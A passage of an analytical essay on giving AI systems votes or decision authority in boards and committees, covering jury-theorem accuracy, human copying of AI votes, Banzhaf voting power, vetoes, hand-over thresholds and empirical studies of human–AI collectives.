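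If two people copy the AI, its position always has at least three votes, so it decides everything. The board is then exactly as accurate as the AI, and the other two people's votes never change the result. Compared with independent voting, accuracy rises by one point with the good AI and falls by 21 points with the poor one. A single copier in effect gives either AI a second vote. This improves the board with the good AI, which is accurate enough to deserve the extra weight.

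Board members can't tell from a 4–1 vote alone whether four of them reached the same view separately or one reached it and three agreed. The result looks equally convincing in both cases.

People rarely copy all the time. In a standard model, each voter follows an "opinion leader", who has no vote, with probability π and otherwise votes independently. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) traces this model back to Boland, Proschan and Tong and shows that if the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is π². If voters copy half the time, the correlation is therefore only 0.25, so a board that measured the correlation between its members' votes could easily underestimate how much they copied.

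In the same model, a large group can reliably outvote a mistaken leader only if its members don't copy the leader too often. When the leader is wrong, a voter gets the answer right only by not copying and then judging correctly. For people who are right 70% of the time, the chance of this is 0.7 × (1−π), which falls below one half once π passes 2/7, or about 29%. Above that threshold, adding voters makes the group more likely to repeat the leader's mistakes. On the five-member board, where the AI also votes, accuracy is 90.2% with the good AI and 64.3% with the poor one if each person copies the AI half the time.

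The experiments on discussion suggest that how often people defer to an AI depends on the task and on who else is in the group. A simple protection against deference is to have people record their votes before the AI discloses its own. But they then can't learn from the AI's reasons before voting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry argues that deliberation usually improves individual judgement even as it makes votes more alike. A board could get some of both benefits by voting once before hearing from the AI and again afterwards, then checking who changed their vote.

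Asking several AI systems doesn't remove the problem. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel of independent AI advisers is divided, with at least two on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet the panel is divided about 61% of the time. Disagreement is therefore normal in a good panel and no reason to discard its answer. Unanimity can be a worse sign, because it may come from shared mistakes. Five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are all wrong about once in 400 questions, but five equally accurate advisers that always make the same mistakes are all wrong in three questions out of ten. The user sees the same unanimous answer in both cases.

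### Measuring the AI's power

Giving an AI a vote changes members' voting power as well as the body's accuracy. The Banzhaf measure of voting power, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and which is named after John Banzhaf, counts how often a member is decisive, meaning that the result would change if that member alone voted differently.

Suppose an AI sits on a board of five with one vote each. The other four members can vote yes or no in 16 combinations, and the AI's vote is decisive only in the 6 where they split 2–2. The same count applies to every member, so the AI has the same power as each person.

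If the AI now has two votes, making six in total, and a motion needs four to pass, the AI is decisive whenever two or three of the four people vote yes, which is 10 combinations out of 16. Each person is decisive in only 4 out of 16, so the AI has two and a half times as much power as a person, with twice as many votes.

The table compares several rules for four people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time. A good proposal is one the board should pass, and a bad proposal is one it should reject.

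| Rule | AI decisive | Each person decisive | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, three needed | 6 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Two votes for the AI, four of six needed | 10 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 84.9% | 95.8% |
| One vote each, three needed, AI can veto | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| Optimal weights | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 91.7% | 91.7% |

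The most accurate rule also leaves people with the least power. Moving from equal votes to optimal weights raises accuracy by 2.7 points, but it also makes the AI decisive in 14 combinations instead of 6. Whether the added accuracy justifies the loss of power depends on what else people want from having a vote, which the jury theorem doesn't cover.

The Banzhaf measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it reflects the voting rule but not how members behave. Four people who are each right 70% of the time split evenly in about 26% of decisions, less than the measure's 37.5% (6 out of 16). If two of them copy the AI, the AI's measured power is still 6 out of 16, even though it decides every motion.

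### Casting votes and vetoes

With four people, letting an AI break ties has the same effect as making it an ordinary fifth member. As a fifth member, the AI can't change the result when the people split 4–0 or 3–1, so it decides the result only when they split 2–2. A tie-breaking AI also decides only those motions. Accuracy is therefore again 89.0%, and the AI is again decisive in 6 cases out of 16.

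The two roles differ once somebody is absent. Three people who all vote can't tie, so a tie-breaking AI has no say, while an ordinary AI member still has one vote in four. A tie-breaking AI can also withhold its view until there is a tie, which gives the others less opportunity to copy it. An AI with both an ordinary vote and a casting vote has much more power than an AI with only one of them, because with three people it loses only when all three oppose it.

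A veto gives the AI more power to block proposals than to pass them. Suppose the AI keeps its ordinary vote on the five-member board and can also block any motion. It can stop a proposal that all four people support, but it still needs two of them to pass one. The board rejects more bad proposals than under equal votes (96.5% instead of 89.0%) and passes fewer good ones (82.5%). With the AI that is right only 60% of the time, the board would pass just 55.0% of good proposals. A veto therefore suits decisions in which approving a bad proposal is far worse than rejecting a good one, provided the AI is good at spotting the bad ones.

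The Banzhaf measure also quantifies the veto that VITAL, the program at Deep Knowledge Ventures, held over investments. With six equal votes and four needed to pass, the program would have been decisive in 10 of the 32 combinations of the other members' votes, like each of the five people. If the five people decided by simple majority among themselves, the veto made VITAL decisive in 16 of 32 combinations and each person in only 6.

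### Studies that pool human and AI judgements

Researchers can test the theory by combining judgements that people and AI systems made separately. The people never see the AI's answer, so they can't copy it.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI first decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. This gives the same outcome as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but often needs only one person.

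If people are right 70% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, Berger and colleagues' formula gives an accuracy of 86.8% for a majority vote of two people and the AI. Three people voting by majority reach 78.4%, and the AI alone reaches 90%. The AI does better alone because its optimal weight is 2.20, while the two people's weights, about 0.85 each, total only 1.69. Even when both people oppose the AI, it is more likely to be right. At least three such people would have to oppose it before they were more likely to be right.

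The real data showed the same order. Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. In all six, the procedure was more accurate than the majority of three people but less accurate than the machine alone. Its lead over the majority ranged from 2.3 points (rearrest) to 10.4 points (one of the skin cancer datasets), and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. The machine alone was more accurate even on rearrest, where it was only slightly better than people and the theory for independent errors predicted that the mixed group would do better, probably because human and machine errors overlapped too much.

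A mixed group can be more accurate than either people or AI alone when the two are about equally good and make different mistakes. If the AI in the formula is right 72% of the time and all errors are independent, the procedure is right 79.2% of the time, which is better than the AI alone and slightly better than three people.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found an example of this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform for 2,133 written medical cases, and gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each physician or model supplied up to five ranked diagnoses. A diagnosis received one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and this score was multiplied by a weight for the physician or model that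 supplied it. The diagnosis with the highest total came first in the group's list.

Groups of physicians and models generally did better than physicians alone or models alone. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician, and even the weakest model, which was worse than the average physician, usually helped a little. Physicians also helped by listing correct diagnoses that the models missed. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those missed cases, and a group of five physicians had listed it in 55% to 65%. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with physicians, particularly when they were wrong, so a physician added something that another model would not have.

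Pooling worked so well partly because the question was open-ended. A diagnosis has tens of thousands of possible answers, so members who are wrong usually disagree with each other, while those who are right agree. On a yes-or-no question, any two members who are wrong have chosen the same answer. A board's final vote is usually yes or no, which suits pooling less. Pooling may help boards more at an earlier stage, when members are still suggesting possible causes of a problem or new markets to enter.

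Zöller and colleagues also had trouble estimating p. Every model had diagnosed every case, so they could estimate a weight for each model, but many physicians had diagnosed only a few cases, so all physicians had to share one weight. If 40,000 diagnoses with known answers are too few to rate individual doctors, a board has little hope of rating its directors from their votes. Even with equal weights, though, the mixed groups generally beat individual physicians and models.

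The improvement from a mixed group may be smaller today, because the models date from 2023 and 2024, and people have fewer AI errors to correct as AI gets more accurate. The improvement then depends on whether people still avoid the errors that AI makes. Zöller and colleagues also regard the improvement as an upper bound for clinical practice, because the platform's editors may have left out very common and very rare cases.

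*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests that people can still help a stronger AI on cases where its confidence is low. In a rating task, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, single people 75.1% and the majority of several people 80.6%. But when the AI's confidence was low, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people reached 71.3%. Leaving those cases to people and the rest to the AI was significantly more accurate than using the AI alone. Giving the AI's vote a fixed weight can't achieve this, because it treats the AI as equally reliable on every question. A board could instead weight its AI's vote according to the AI's confidence in each case, although this only helps if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

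All three studies used questions with known answers and people who never met. Boards argue before they vote, and Berger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pooling results therefore suggest what a mixed group could achieve if its members kept their judgements separate.

### Decisions without a correct answer

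Suppose a town's planning group has to choose between a playground and a car park for an empty plot. An AI may forecast better than anyone how many people would use each. The group still has to decide how much children's play matters compared with shopkeepers' trade, and there may be no fact that makes one answer correct. In that case, nobody has a probability p of being right, so the formula for weights can't be applied. The AI's excellent forecasting record then gives it no claim to a larger vote, or to any vote.

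Some philosophers would reply that moral questions do have correct answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be enough for the theorem if a society had settled on a shared standard before the group votes. But even if correct answers exist, the group can't weight anyone's vote without a way to check who tends to get them right, and it has no way to check this for contested values.

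The trouble is often that the group hasn't said what it is deciding. "Which option do most residents prefer?" has a correct answer, and an AI that has analysed a good survey might be the best judge of it. "Which option should we build?" is a different question, because the group may have reasons to go against the majority. The group can count the AI's well-founded answer to the first question as a vote on the second without anyone noticing.

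Values also enter decisions that look factual. A skin cancer classifier produces a probability, and someone must choose the threshold above which it votes "malignant". Berger and colleagues show that moving this threshold trades missed tumours against false alarms, and that the right setting depends on how bad each mistake is. A board's AI needs a similar threshold for acceptable risk, and whoever chooses it makes a value judgement that the AI applies every time it votes.

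Voting power is calculated the same way whether or not the question has a correct answer. If a planning group has four residents and an AI, and the residents split 2–2 over a playground, the AI's vote decides which two residents get their way.

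## Making each decision together or dividing the decisions

If a planning group doesn't want its AI to settle a 2–2 split over a playground, it can leave that decision to its human members and let the AI decide other matters. The group would then be dividing authority between the humans and the AI instead of having them share it in each decision.

The two arrangements take different amounts of people's time. Suppose a town's budget committee has five human members and receives 300 requests for money a year. If the committee shares authority with an AI, all six members have to consider every request before they vote, so the people still have to read all 300, however fast the AI reads. If the committee distributes authority, people read only the requests that come to them. But they have to agree beforehand on who decides what, and they don't see the requests the AI decides alone.

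### Four ways to divide authority

The simplest division is by type of decision. The committee assigns each kind of request it receives to people or to the AI. The AI might handle replacements for worn-out equipment while people handle new programmes. Everybody knows in advance who will decide, but the categories are crude. For example, a request to replace a boiler looks routine even when the real question is whether to keep the building open.

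The committee can also divide authority by case, so the AI might decide one boiler request and the committee another. The AI assesses every request and estimates how likely its own answer is to be right. If the estimate is high enough, the AI decides; otherwise it passes the request to the committee, preferably with a note on what made it unsure.

A single decision can be divided by stage. Usually the AI reads the requests and drafts a budget, and people then approve, amend or reject it. People can also choose first and let the AI veto their choice, as VITAL could at Deep Knowledge Ventures. In either order, whoever proposes has a good deal of power, because the other party never sees the options the proposer dropped.

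Finally, the committee can let the AI act alone when a decision costs less than a set amount or can still be undone, and require it to ask for approval otherwise. For example, the AI might award up to £2,000, provided that the committee can cancel the award within a month. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose three levels of risk. The AI decides low-risk routine matters, proposes decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only supports the people deciding when the risk is high. They add that a person's choice has to change the outcome. If a doctor disputes an AI's diagnosis, the system must let the doctor correct it and then act on the correction.

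### When the AI should hand over a case

A division by case needs a cut-off. The AI should hand over a request when the expected loss from letting it decide is greater than the expected loss from letting people decide, including the cost of their time. If a mistake costs L, the AI is right with probability q, the committee is right with probability h, and a review costs c, the AI should hand over when

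(1 − q) × L > (1 − h) × L + c.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the town £2,000, whether by funding a bad project or refusing a good one. The committee is right 90% of the time, and a review takes £100 worth of its members' time. Its expected loss is £200 from mistakes plus £100 for the review, or £300. The AI should decide when its confidence in its answer is above 85%, because its expected loss is then below £300. At 95% confidence, its expected loss is £100, so it should decide. At 70%, its expected loss is £600, so it should hand the request to the committee.

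The cut-off depends on what is at stake:

| Cost of a mistake | Expected loss if the committee decides | The AI decides if it is at least this sure |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | £120 | Always |
| £400 | £140 | 65% |
| £2,000 | £300 | 85% |
| £20,000 | £2,100 | 89.5% |

On the £200 requests, even an AI that is guessing loses only £100 on average, which is less than the committee would lose. A limit on cost is therefore a rough version of the same rule. But the cut-off never rises above 90%, the committee's own accuracy, however high the stakes. High stakes alone don't justify handing a decision to people. The people must also be better at that decision, or there must be another reason to want them, such as having somebody to hold responsible.

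The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Suppose funding a bad project costs £4,000 and refusing a good one costs £1,000. If the AI is 85% sure that a project is good, approving it has an expected loss of £600, against £245 if the committee decides, so the AI should leave the decision to the committee. If the AI is 85% sure that a project is bad, rejecting it has an expected loss of £150, against £455 for the committee, so the AI should reject it alone. Applicants may well find it unfair that, at the same level of confidence, the AI can reject a project alone but not approve one, even though this saves the town money.

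The rule depends on how well the AI estimates its own accuracy. If the AI reports 95% confidence in the £2,000 requests but is right only 80% of the time, it will decide them itself at an expected loss of £400 each, when the committee could have decided them for £300 each. When the AI's confidence helps predict whether it is right, dividing the decisions can work well, as it did in the rating task described earlier.

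### Who decides in practice

Assigning a decision to somebody doesn't guarantee that they will really make it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why with a model of a boss and a subordinate who must choose a project. Each would prefer a different project, but at first neither can tell the projects apart, and some of them are disastrous. Both can try to find out which is which, and the boss succeeds with probability E.

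If the boss has formal authority and knows the projects, she picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she doesn't know them, she approves his proposal, because his favourite is still worth something to her and choosing blindly could be a disaster. In that case he has real authority, although she could have refused. A boss with too many decisions to make learns little about each one and approves most proposals.

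Her right to overrule him also makes him work less hard, so he learns less. While she has that right, his research benefits him only when she hasn't found out for herself, so he gains (1 − E) × b from it, where E is the probability that she finds out and b is the value of his favourite project to him. If she gives up the right, his gain rises to (1 − βE) × b, where β is the fraction of b that he would get from her favourite. For example, if she finds out 60% of the time and her favourite is worth half as much to him as his own, his gain from research is 0.4b when she can overrule him and 0.7b when she can't.

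Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop the project later, at a cost. The boss then steps in only when the project is bad enough to justify that cost. A committee has the same arrangement if it lets its AI award grants and can cancel them within a month. If cancelling an award wastes £500 of work, the committee should let the award stand when it is only £300 worse than the best alternative.

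*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the boss's own research with an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E and needs no motivation, while the human employee has to make an effort and has their own preferences. The organisation chooses which of the two gets the final say. If the one with the final say finds nothing, it accepts the other's recommendation.

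Suppose the town gives its grants officer an AI. The best grant is worth 100 points to the town, and the officer's favourite is worth 80. The town's best grant is worth half as much to the officer as their own favourite. If the officer's effort costs take the simple quadratic form that Athey and colleagues use in their example, their equations give these results:

| AI finds the best grant | Officer finds out, AI has final say | Value to the town | Officer finds out, officer has final say | Value to the town |
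|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80.0 | 100% | 80.0 |
| 40% | 60% | 68.8 | 80% | 72.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 72.8 | 70% | 74.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 83.2 | 60% | 80.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 100.0 | 50% | 90.0 |

A mediocre AI leaves the town worse off than no AI, because the officer relies on it and stops looking. The officer works harder when he or she has the final say, so the officer should have it unless the AI succeeds more than about two-thirds of the time, in which case the AI should. The working paper concludes that the AI should always have the final say with effort costs of this form, but that conclusion comes from an inverted fraction and contradicts the paper's own payoff equations.

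In the model, an organisation can therefore do better by choosing a less accurate AI than it could have. In the example, an AI that succeeds 20% of the time is worth more to the town than one that succeeds 40% of the time, whoever has the final say. Athey and colleagues use "unreliable" for an AI that an organisation deliberately keeps below its potential. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which is biased towards options that the employee particularly dislikes. An employee who has the final say will then work harder to avoid falling back on the AI's choice. Both kinds of AI only make sense if the employee's effort matters and responds strongly to the AI's quality. If an almost perfect AI is available, the organisation should use it and let it decide.

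The example exaggerates the damage because it assumes that an officer without an AI always finds everything out. The model also leaves out other ways to motivate people, such as paying them for catching the AI's mistakes.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that the underlying problem is that a person who trusts an AI has little reason to check it, an idea he tested on real recruiters. In his model, a recruiter can always get the right answer by putting in effort C, measured on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. The recruiter makes that effort only if the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's signal, is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, the recruiter checks candidates whose probability of being good is between 20% and 80% and accepts the AI's view of the rest. This is also a hand-over rule, but the recruiter applies it privately and considers only their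 own interests.

In one experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability, which a test had measured. The recruiters randomly received a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and those with an AI were told roughly how good it was. Recruiters with the good AI spent less time on the applications, followed its recommendations more automatically and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI.

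The difference in accuracy was small, though. Collins (2024) calculates in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the good one. By itself, the worse AI was right about 75% of the time and the good one about 85%, so the firm would have done best to use the good AI alone. Collins also doubts that the result would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the two systems given to recruiters differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figures. The experiment is decent evidence that people relax when they think an AI is good, but it only weakly supports buying a worse one.

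### Do people and AI decide better together?

In most experiments on joint decisions, a person gets advice from an AI and makes the final decision, as the recruiters did. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems. The analysis expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary.

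People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss appeared in decision tasks, where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. An AI that was right 73% of the time raised people's accuracy at classifying pictures of birds from 81% to 90%. On fake hotel reviews, an equally accurate AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues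 suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The loss might disappear with newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the same analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023.

However, the 2026 follow-up (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) found the loss again. It included only experiments with generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results also included a measure of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This loss is slightly larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference does not show that the loss has grown.

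The new estimate has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers, and the human researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The results also vary widely between experiments, and removing outliers shrinks the loss to −0.20. Peer review takes time, so many of the AI systems in these papers are probably well behind current ones. Still, nothing in the analysis suggests that better AI has made people better at overseeing it. If AI improves faster than people's judgement of when to trust it, the loss could grow.

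These results count against giving people the final say on every decision where the AI is more accurate. They are weaker evidence about shared authority, because hardly any of these systems gave the AI its own vote. They also don't settle whether dividing the decisions is better. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned different parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combinations outperformed the better of people or AI alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could easily be negative. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This finding is promising but tentative, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests and the experiments also differed in other ways.

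### Two designs for dividing authority

Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, designed a way to divide decisions by stage in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These are online organisations whose members vote on proposals, usually with voting power proportional to the digital tokens they hold. QOC stands for question, options and criteria. A typical question is whether to fund a project, and the options are yes and no. The members agree beforehand on the criteria and their weights.

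When a proposal comes in, the system identifies the groups it affects, such as users or technical experts, and sets up one or more AI agents to represent each group. Every agent scores both options from 0 to 100 on each criterion. The system averages the scores, multiplies the averages by the weights and adds them up. The members receive the result as a recommendation and make the final decision. Afterwards, the system publishes a report with the scores for each criterion.

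Suppose the weights are 50% for benefit to the community, 30% for feasibility and 20% for financial sustainability. If the agents give funding the project average scores of 80, 70 and 20, its weighted total is 65. If they give rejecting it 30, 40 and 80, that total is 43, so the agents recommend funding the project. The members can see that financial sustainability is the weak point and might approve the project for one year only. They have also made the most important value judgement themselves, by setting the weights.

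In a later stage of the plan, the agents' result becomes the decision without anyone ratifying it. Jansen and Verdot compared the system's decisions with people's by testing it with three OpenAI models on 102 past votes from an organisation called PowerDAO. The model they list as GPT-4-mini agreed with the members on 66.7% of proposals, GPT-5-mini on 54.9% and GPT-5 on about 52%. The stronger models rejected far more of the proposals the members had accepted.

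The members had accepted 70 of the 102 proposals, so approving every proposal would have matched their decisions 68.6% of the time, more often than any of the models did. Jansen and Verdot then gave a wrong approval ten times the penalty of a wrong rejection. GPT-5 had the lowest total penalty of the models, at 76, but rejecting every proposal would have scored 70. Both comparisons also assume that the members' votes were correct, although GPT-5 may have been right to reject some projects that they funded.

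Nobody ratified anything in the test, so it can't show whether ratification works, but it does show how much work ratifiers would have. To keep their own standards, PowerDAO's members would have to overrule GPT-5 on 49 of 102 proposals. Jansen and Verdot report that as few as 20–30% of token holders take part even in important DAO votes, often because they don't feel informed enough. Members who feel uninformed seem unlikely to dispute an AI's scores on about half of the proposals.

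In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) propose a way for companies to combine several kinds of division. They break every action into a trigger, a decision and its execution, with optional checks after the decision and after the execution. People, an AI or both can be in charge of each step. An "orchestrator", who can be a person or an AI, assigns the steps according to how routine the problem is, how serious the consequences are, how clear the goal is, how many solutions there could be and whether the AI has access to the knowledge it needs.

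In the first example, an AI decides whether the paint on a car part is faulty and sorts the part. The company has thousands of earlier cases, there are only two possible answers, and a mistake does little harm, so the AI does everything. When a new kind of part arrives, the AI still decides and sorts, but a person checks its work. The second example is choosing a site for a factory. This happens rarely and is hard to undo, and much of the relevant knowledge is scattered around the company. The AI can screen locations and challenge people's reasoning, but people remain in charge.

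An AI that notices it lacks the necessary knowledge should reduce its own authority and ask a person. Marx and colleagues also suggest that an AI should occasionally give people cases it could have decided, so that people keep the skills to take over. This seems a more sensible way to keep people attentive than giving them a worse AI. However, the proposal comes from a position paper, and nobody has tested the whole scheme. If the orchestrator is an AI, it has a great deal of real authority, because it chooses which decisions people make.

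### Where the arrangements fail

Ratification often makes people comfortable with an AI's proposals, but it protects them only if the ratifiers examine those proposals, and a legal duty of human oversight doesn't make anyone more attentive. Suppose a committee receives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. If the members properly examine one in five and spot 90% of the mistakes in those, they will catch fewer than two mistakes on average. The minutes will still record human approval for all 100.

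Ratifiers may miss the AI's errors even if they look at each recommendation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy fell too. Recording their own view first would probably help ratifiers, as it helps voters, but it would take up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. The committee could also include some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many its members reject.

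When the AI decides some cases alone, the danger is that it will decide cases it should have sent to people. It may be overconfident, or an unusual request may look like an ordinary one. Applicants also learn where the boundary is. If the AI can approve anything up to £2,000, an applicant who needs £6,000 may send in four requests for £1,500. The committee won't notice any of this by reviewing the cases it receives, so it has to check a random sample of those the AI decided alone. A small sample can easily miss mistakes. If the AI gets 10% of its own cases wrong, a sample of 10 contains no mistakes about 35% of the time, compared with about 4% for a sample of 30.

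Dividing authority also causes trouble when decisions depend on each other. Suppose the budget committee has £100,000 left for the year and promises £80,000 of it for a library roof. Meanwhile, the AI approves 25 requests for £1,500 each. The town has overspent by £17,500, although each decision looked reasonable by itself. A cap on the AI's total spending would have prevented this, but it wouldn't stop the AI from buying computers for a branch library that the committee is about to close.

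Shared authority handles such links better, because the same members see both decisions. Companies have long dealt with the problem by keeping linked decisions together. Aghion and Tirole note that firms usually let divisions handle purchasing and manufacturing, but keep decisions that affect the rest of the firm, such as advertising or union bargaining, at headquarters. The budget committee could likewise send every request about the libraries, however small, to one decider.

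## One AI for the whole group or one for each member

A budget committee that lets AI make some of its decisions, or gives it a vote, must also choose between one system for the whole group and one for each member. The choice determines who instructs the AI, who sees its answers and whose interests it serves.

With a common AI, everybody shares one set of instructions, probably written by the chair or the secretary. All the members can see the same answers, and the AI is supposed to serve the committee as a whole. With individual agents, each member writes their own instructions, may be the only person to see the replies, and can expect the agent to take their side. A member who wants to save a library can ask their own agent for the best case against closing it. A common AI that argued only that case would fail the members who disagree.

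Suppose a surveyor's report puts the cost of a library roof at £80,000, but an AI advising a five-member committee misreads it as £60,000. If the committee shares one AI, all five members start from the wrong figure and nobody has a reason to check it. If each member has a separate AI and only one misreads the report, the members will notice that their figures differ, but they may spend much of the meeting arguing about whose AI is right. If the five AIs are copies of one model, they may all make the same mistake.

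Individual agents let members keep their different priorities but can also make members less equal. A member who pays for a better system, or is better at instructing one, comes to the meeting with better arguments.

### What a common AI has to know

A shared AI can help a group most when each member knows something the others don't. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* with 215 students in Germany, whom they divided into 81 teams. Each team played an airline's selection committee and had up to 30 minutes to choose one of four pilots.

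The team had ten facts about each pilot. Gamma, the best pilot, had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good points and six bad ones. The researchers distributed the facts so that no member could see this alone. Every member knew the other pilots' good points and Gamma's bad ones, but most of Gamma's good points and all of the other pilots' bad points were split between the members. Each member's sheet therefore listed three good and three bad points for Gamma, and four good and two bad points for every other pilot. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the team can reliably find the right answer only by pooling its facts.

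In an experiment by Zercher and colleagues, some teams shared a chatbot called Alex, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers call Alex's knowledge "centralised" if it had every fact and "asymmetric" if it had only the facts on one member's sheet. Teams with either version shared one chatbot, so the experiment didn't compare a shared AI with a separate AI for each member.

| Team | What the chatbot knew | Teams that chose Gamma | Split-up facts mentioned in discussion |
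|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | No chatbot | 7 of 25 (28%) | 39% |
| Three people and a chatbot with centralised knowledge | All 40 facts | 19 of 28 (68%) | 79% |
| Two people and a chatbot with asymmetric knowledge | The 24 facts on the third sheet | 8 of 28 (29%) | 58% |

Picking a pilot at random would have been right 25% of the time, so neither the people alone nor the teams with the partly informed chatbot did much better than chance.

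The fully informed chatbot recommended Gamma, and 79% of its teams took the advice. The partly informed one recommended a worse pilot because its sheet favoured the other pilots, and 41% of its teams followed the recommendation. The rest were right to reject it, but they made poor use of the facts behind it. They discussed the chatbot's facts at length, often questioned them, and mostly chose a pilot that a member had preferred from the start. All eight of these teams that chose Gamma had a member who favoured Gamma before the discussion.

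Zercher and colleagues suggest that people distrusted facts that no other person in the room could confirm. The researchers hadn't told the teams how much information the chatbot had, so an unfamiliar claim could have been information they lacked or a mistake. A board could avoid some of this confusion by telling members which documents it has given its AI.

The task was easy for the fully informed chatbot. It had all the facts and was told to count every point equally, so it only had to add up the points to find Gamma. The teams with the partly informed chatbot also had one person fewer. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model in the partly informed role might have asked the two people what was on their sheets, and could then have worked out the answer too.

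On a real board, nobody has a complete list of facts to give the AI. Directors know things from other companies, from conversations with staff and from earlier failures, and they may not want to type this into a shared system. An AI that gets only the official papers is probably closer to the partly informed chatbot. A team that trusts a well-informed AI risks being misled if one of its facts is wrong, a risk this experiment didn't test.

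Giving each member an agent wouldn't solve the problem unless the agents exchanged the facts. If each of three agents had one member's sheet and they exchanged only recommendations, they would probably all reject Gamma.

### An adviser, coach or delegate for each member

Members of a group often want different things, so each may prefer an AI that works only for them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave each member of a group their own AI in a bargaining game. Their results cover 243 people in 81 groups of three. The players traded chips of different colours, which were worth different amounts to each player, and these values were private. On each of a game's nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined.

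Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, it recommended a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it. On any turn, players could choose not to use the AI. They couldn't see whether other players were using it, so they couldn't penalise an offer for coming from an AI.

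When asked which kind of AI they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none. But groups earned the most with delegates. In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible total gain. Access to delegates raised this by 8.4 percentage points, coaches by 2.6 and advisers by only 0.6.

The delegates' effect, reported as significant in the paper's abstract, is significant only before correcting for the three comparisons. The correction raises the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if delegates had no effect, from 0.033 to 0.10. The estimate also looks rather high, because it implies that groups with delegates achieved about 62% of the possible gain although their members delegated only about half of their proposals. In simulations where the AI played all three seats, it achieved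 59.5%.

Zhu and colleagues think the adviser and the coach helped less because people weakened the AI's suggestions. Players changed 29% of the adviser's proposed offers before sending them, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. About 70% of players didn't change their offer after hearing from the coach.

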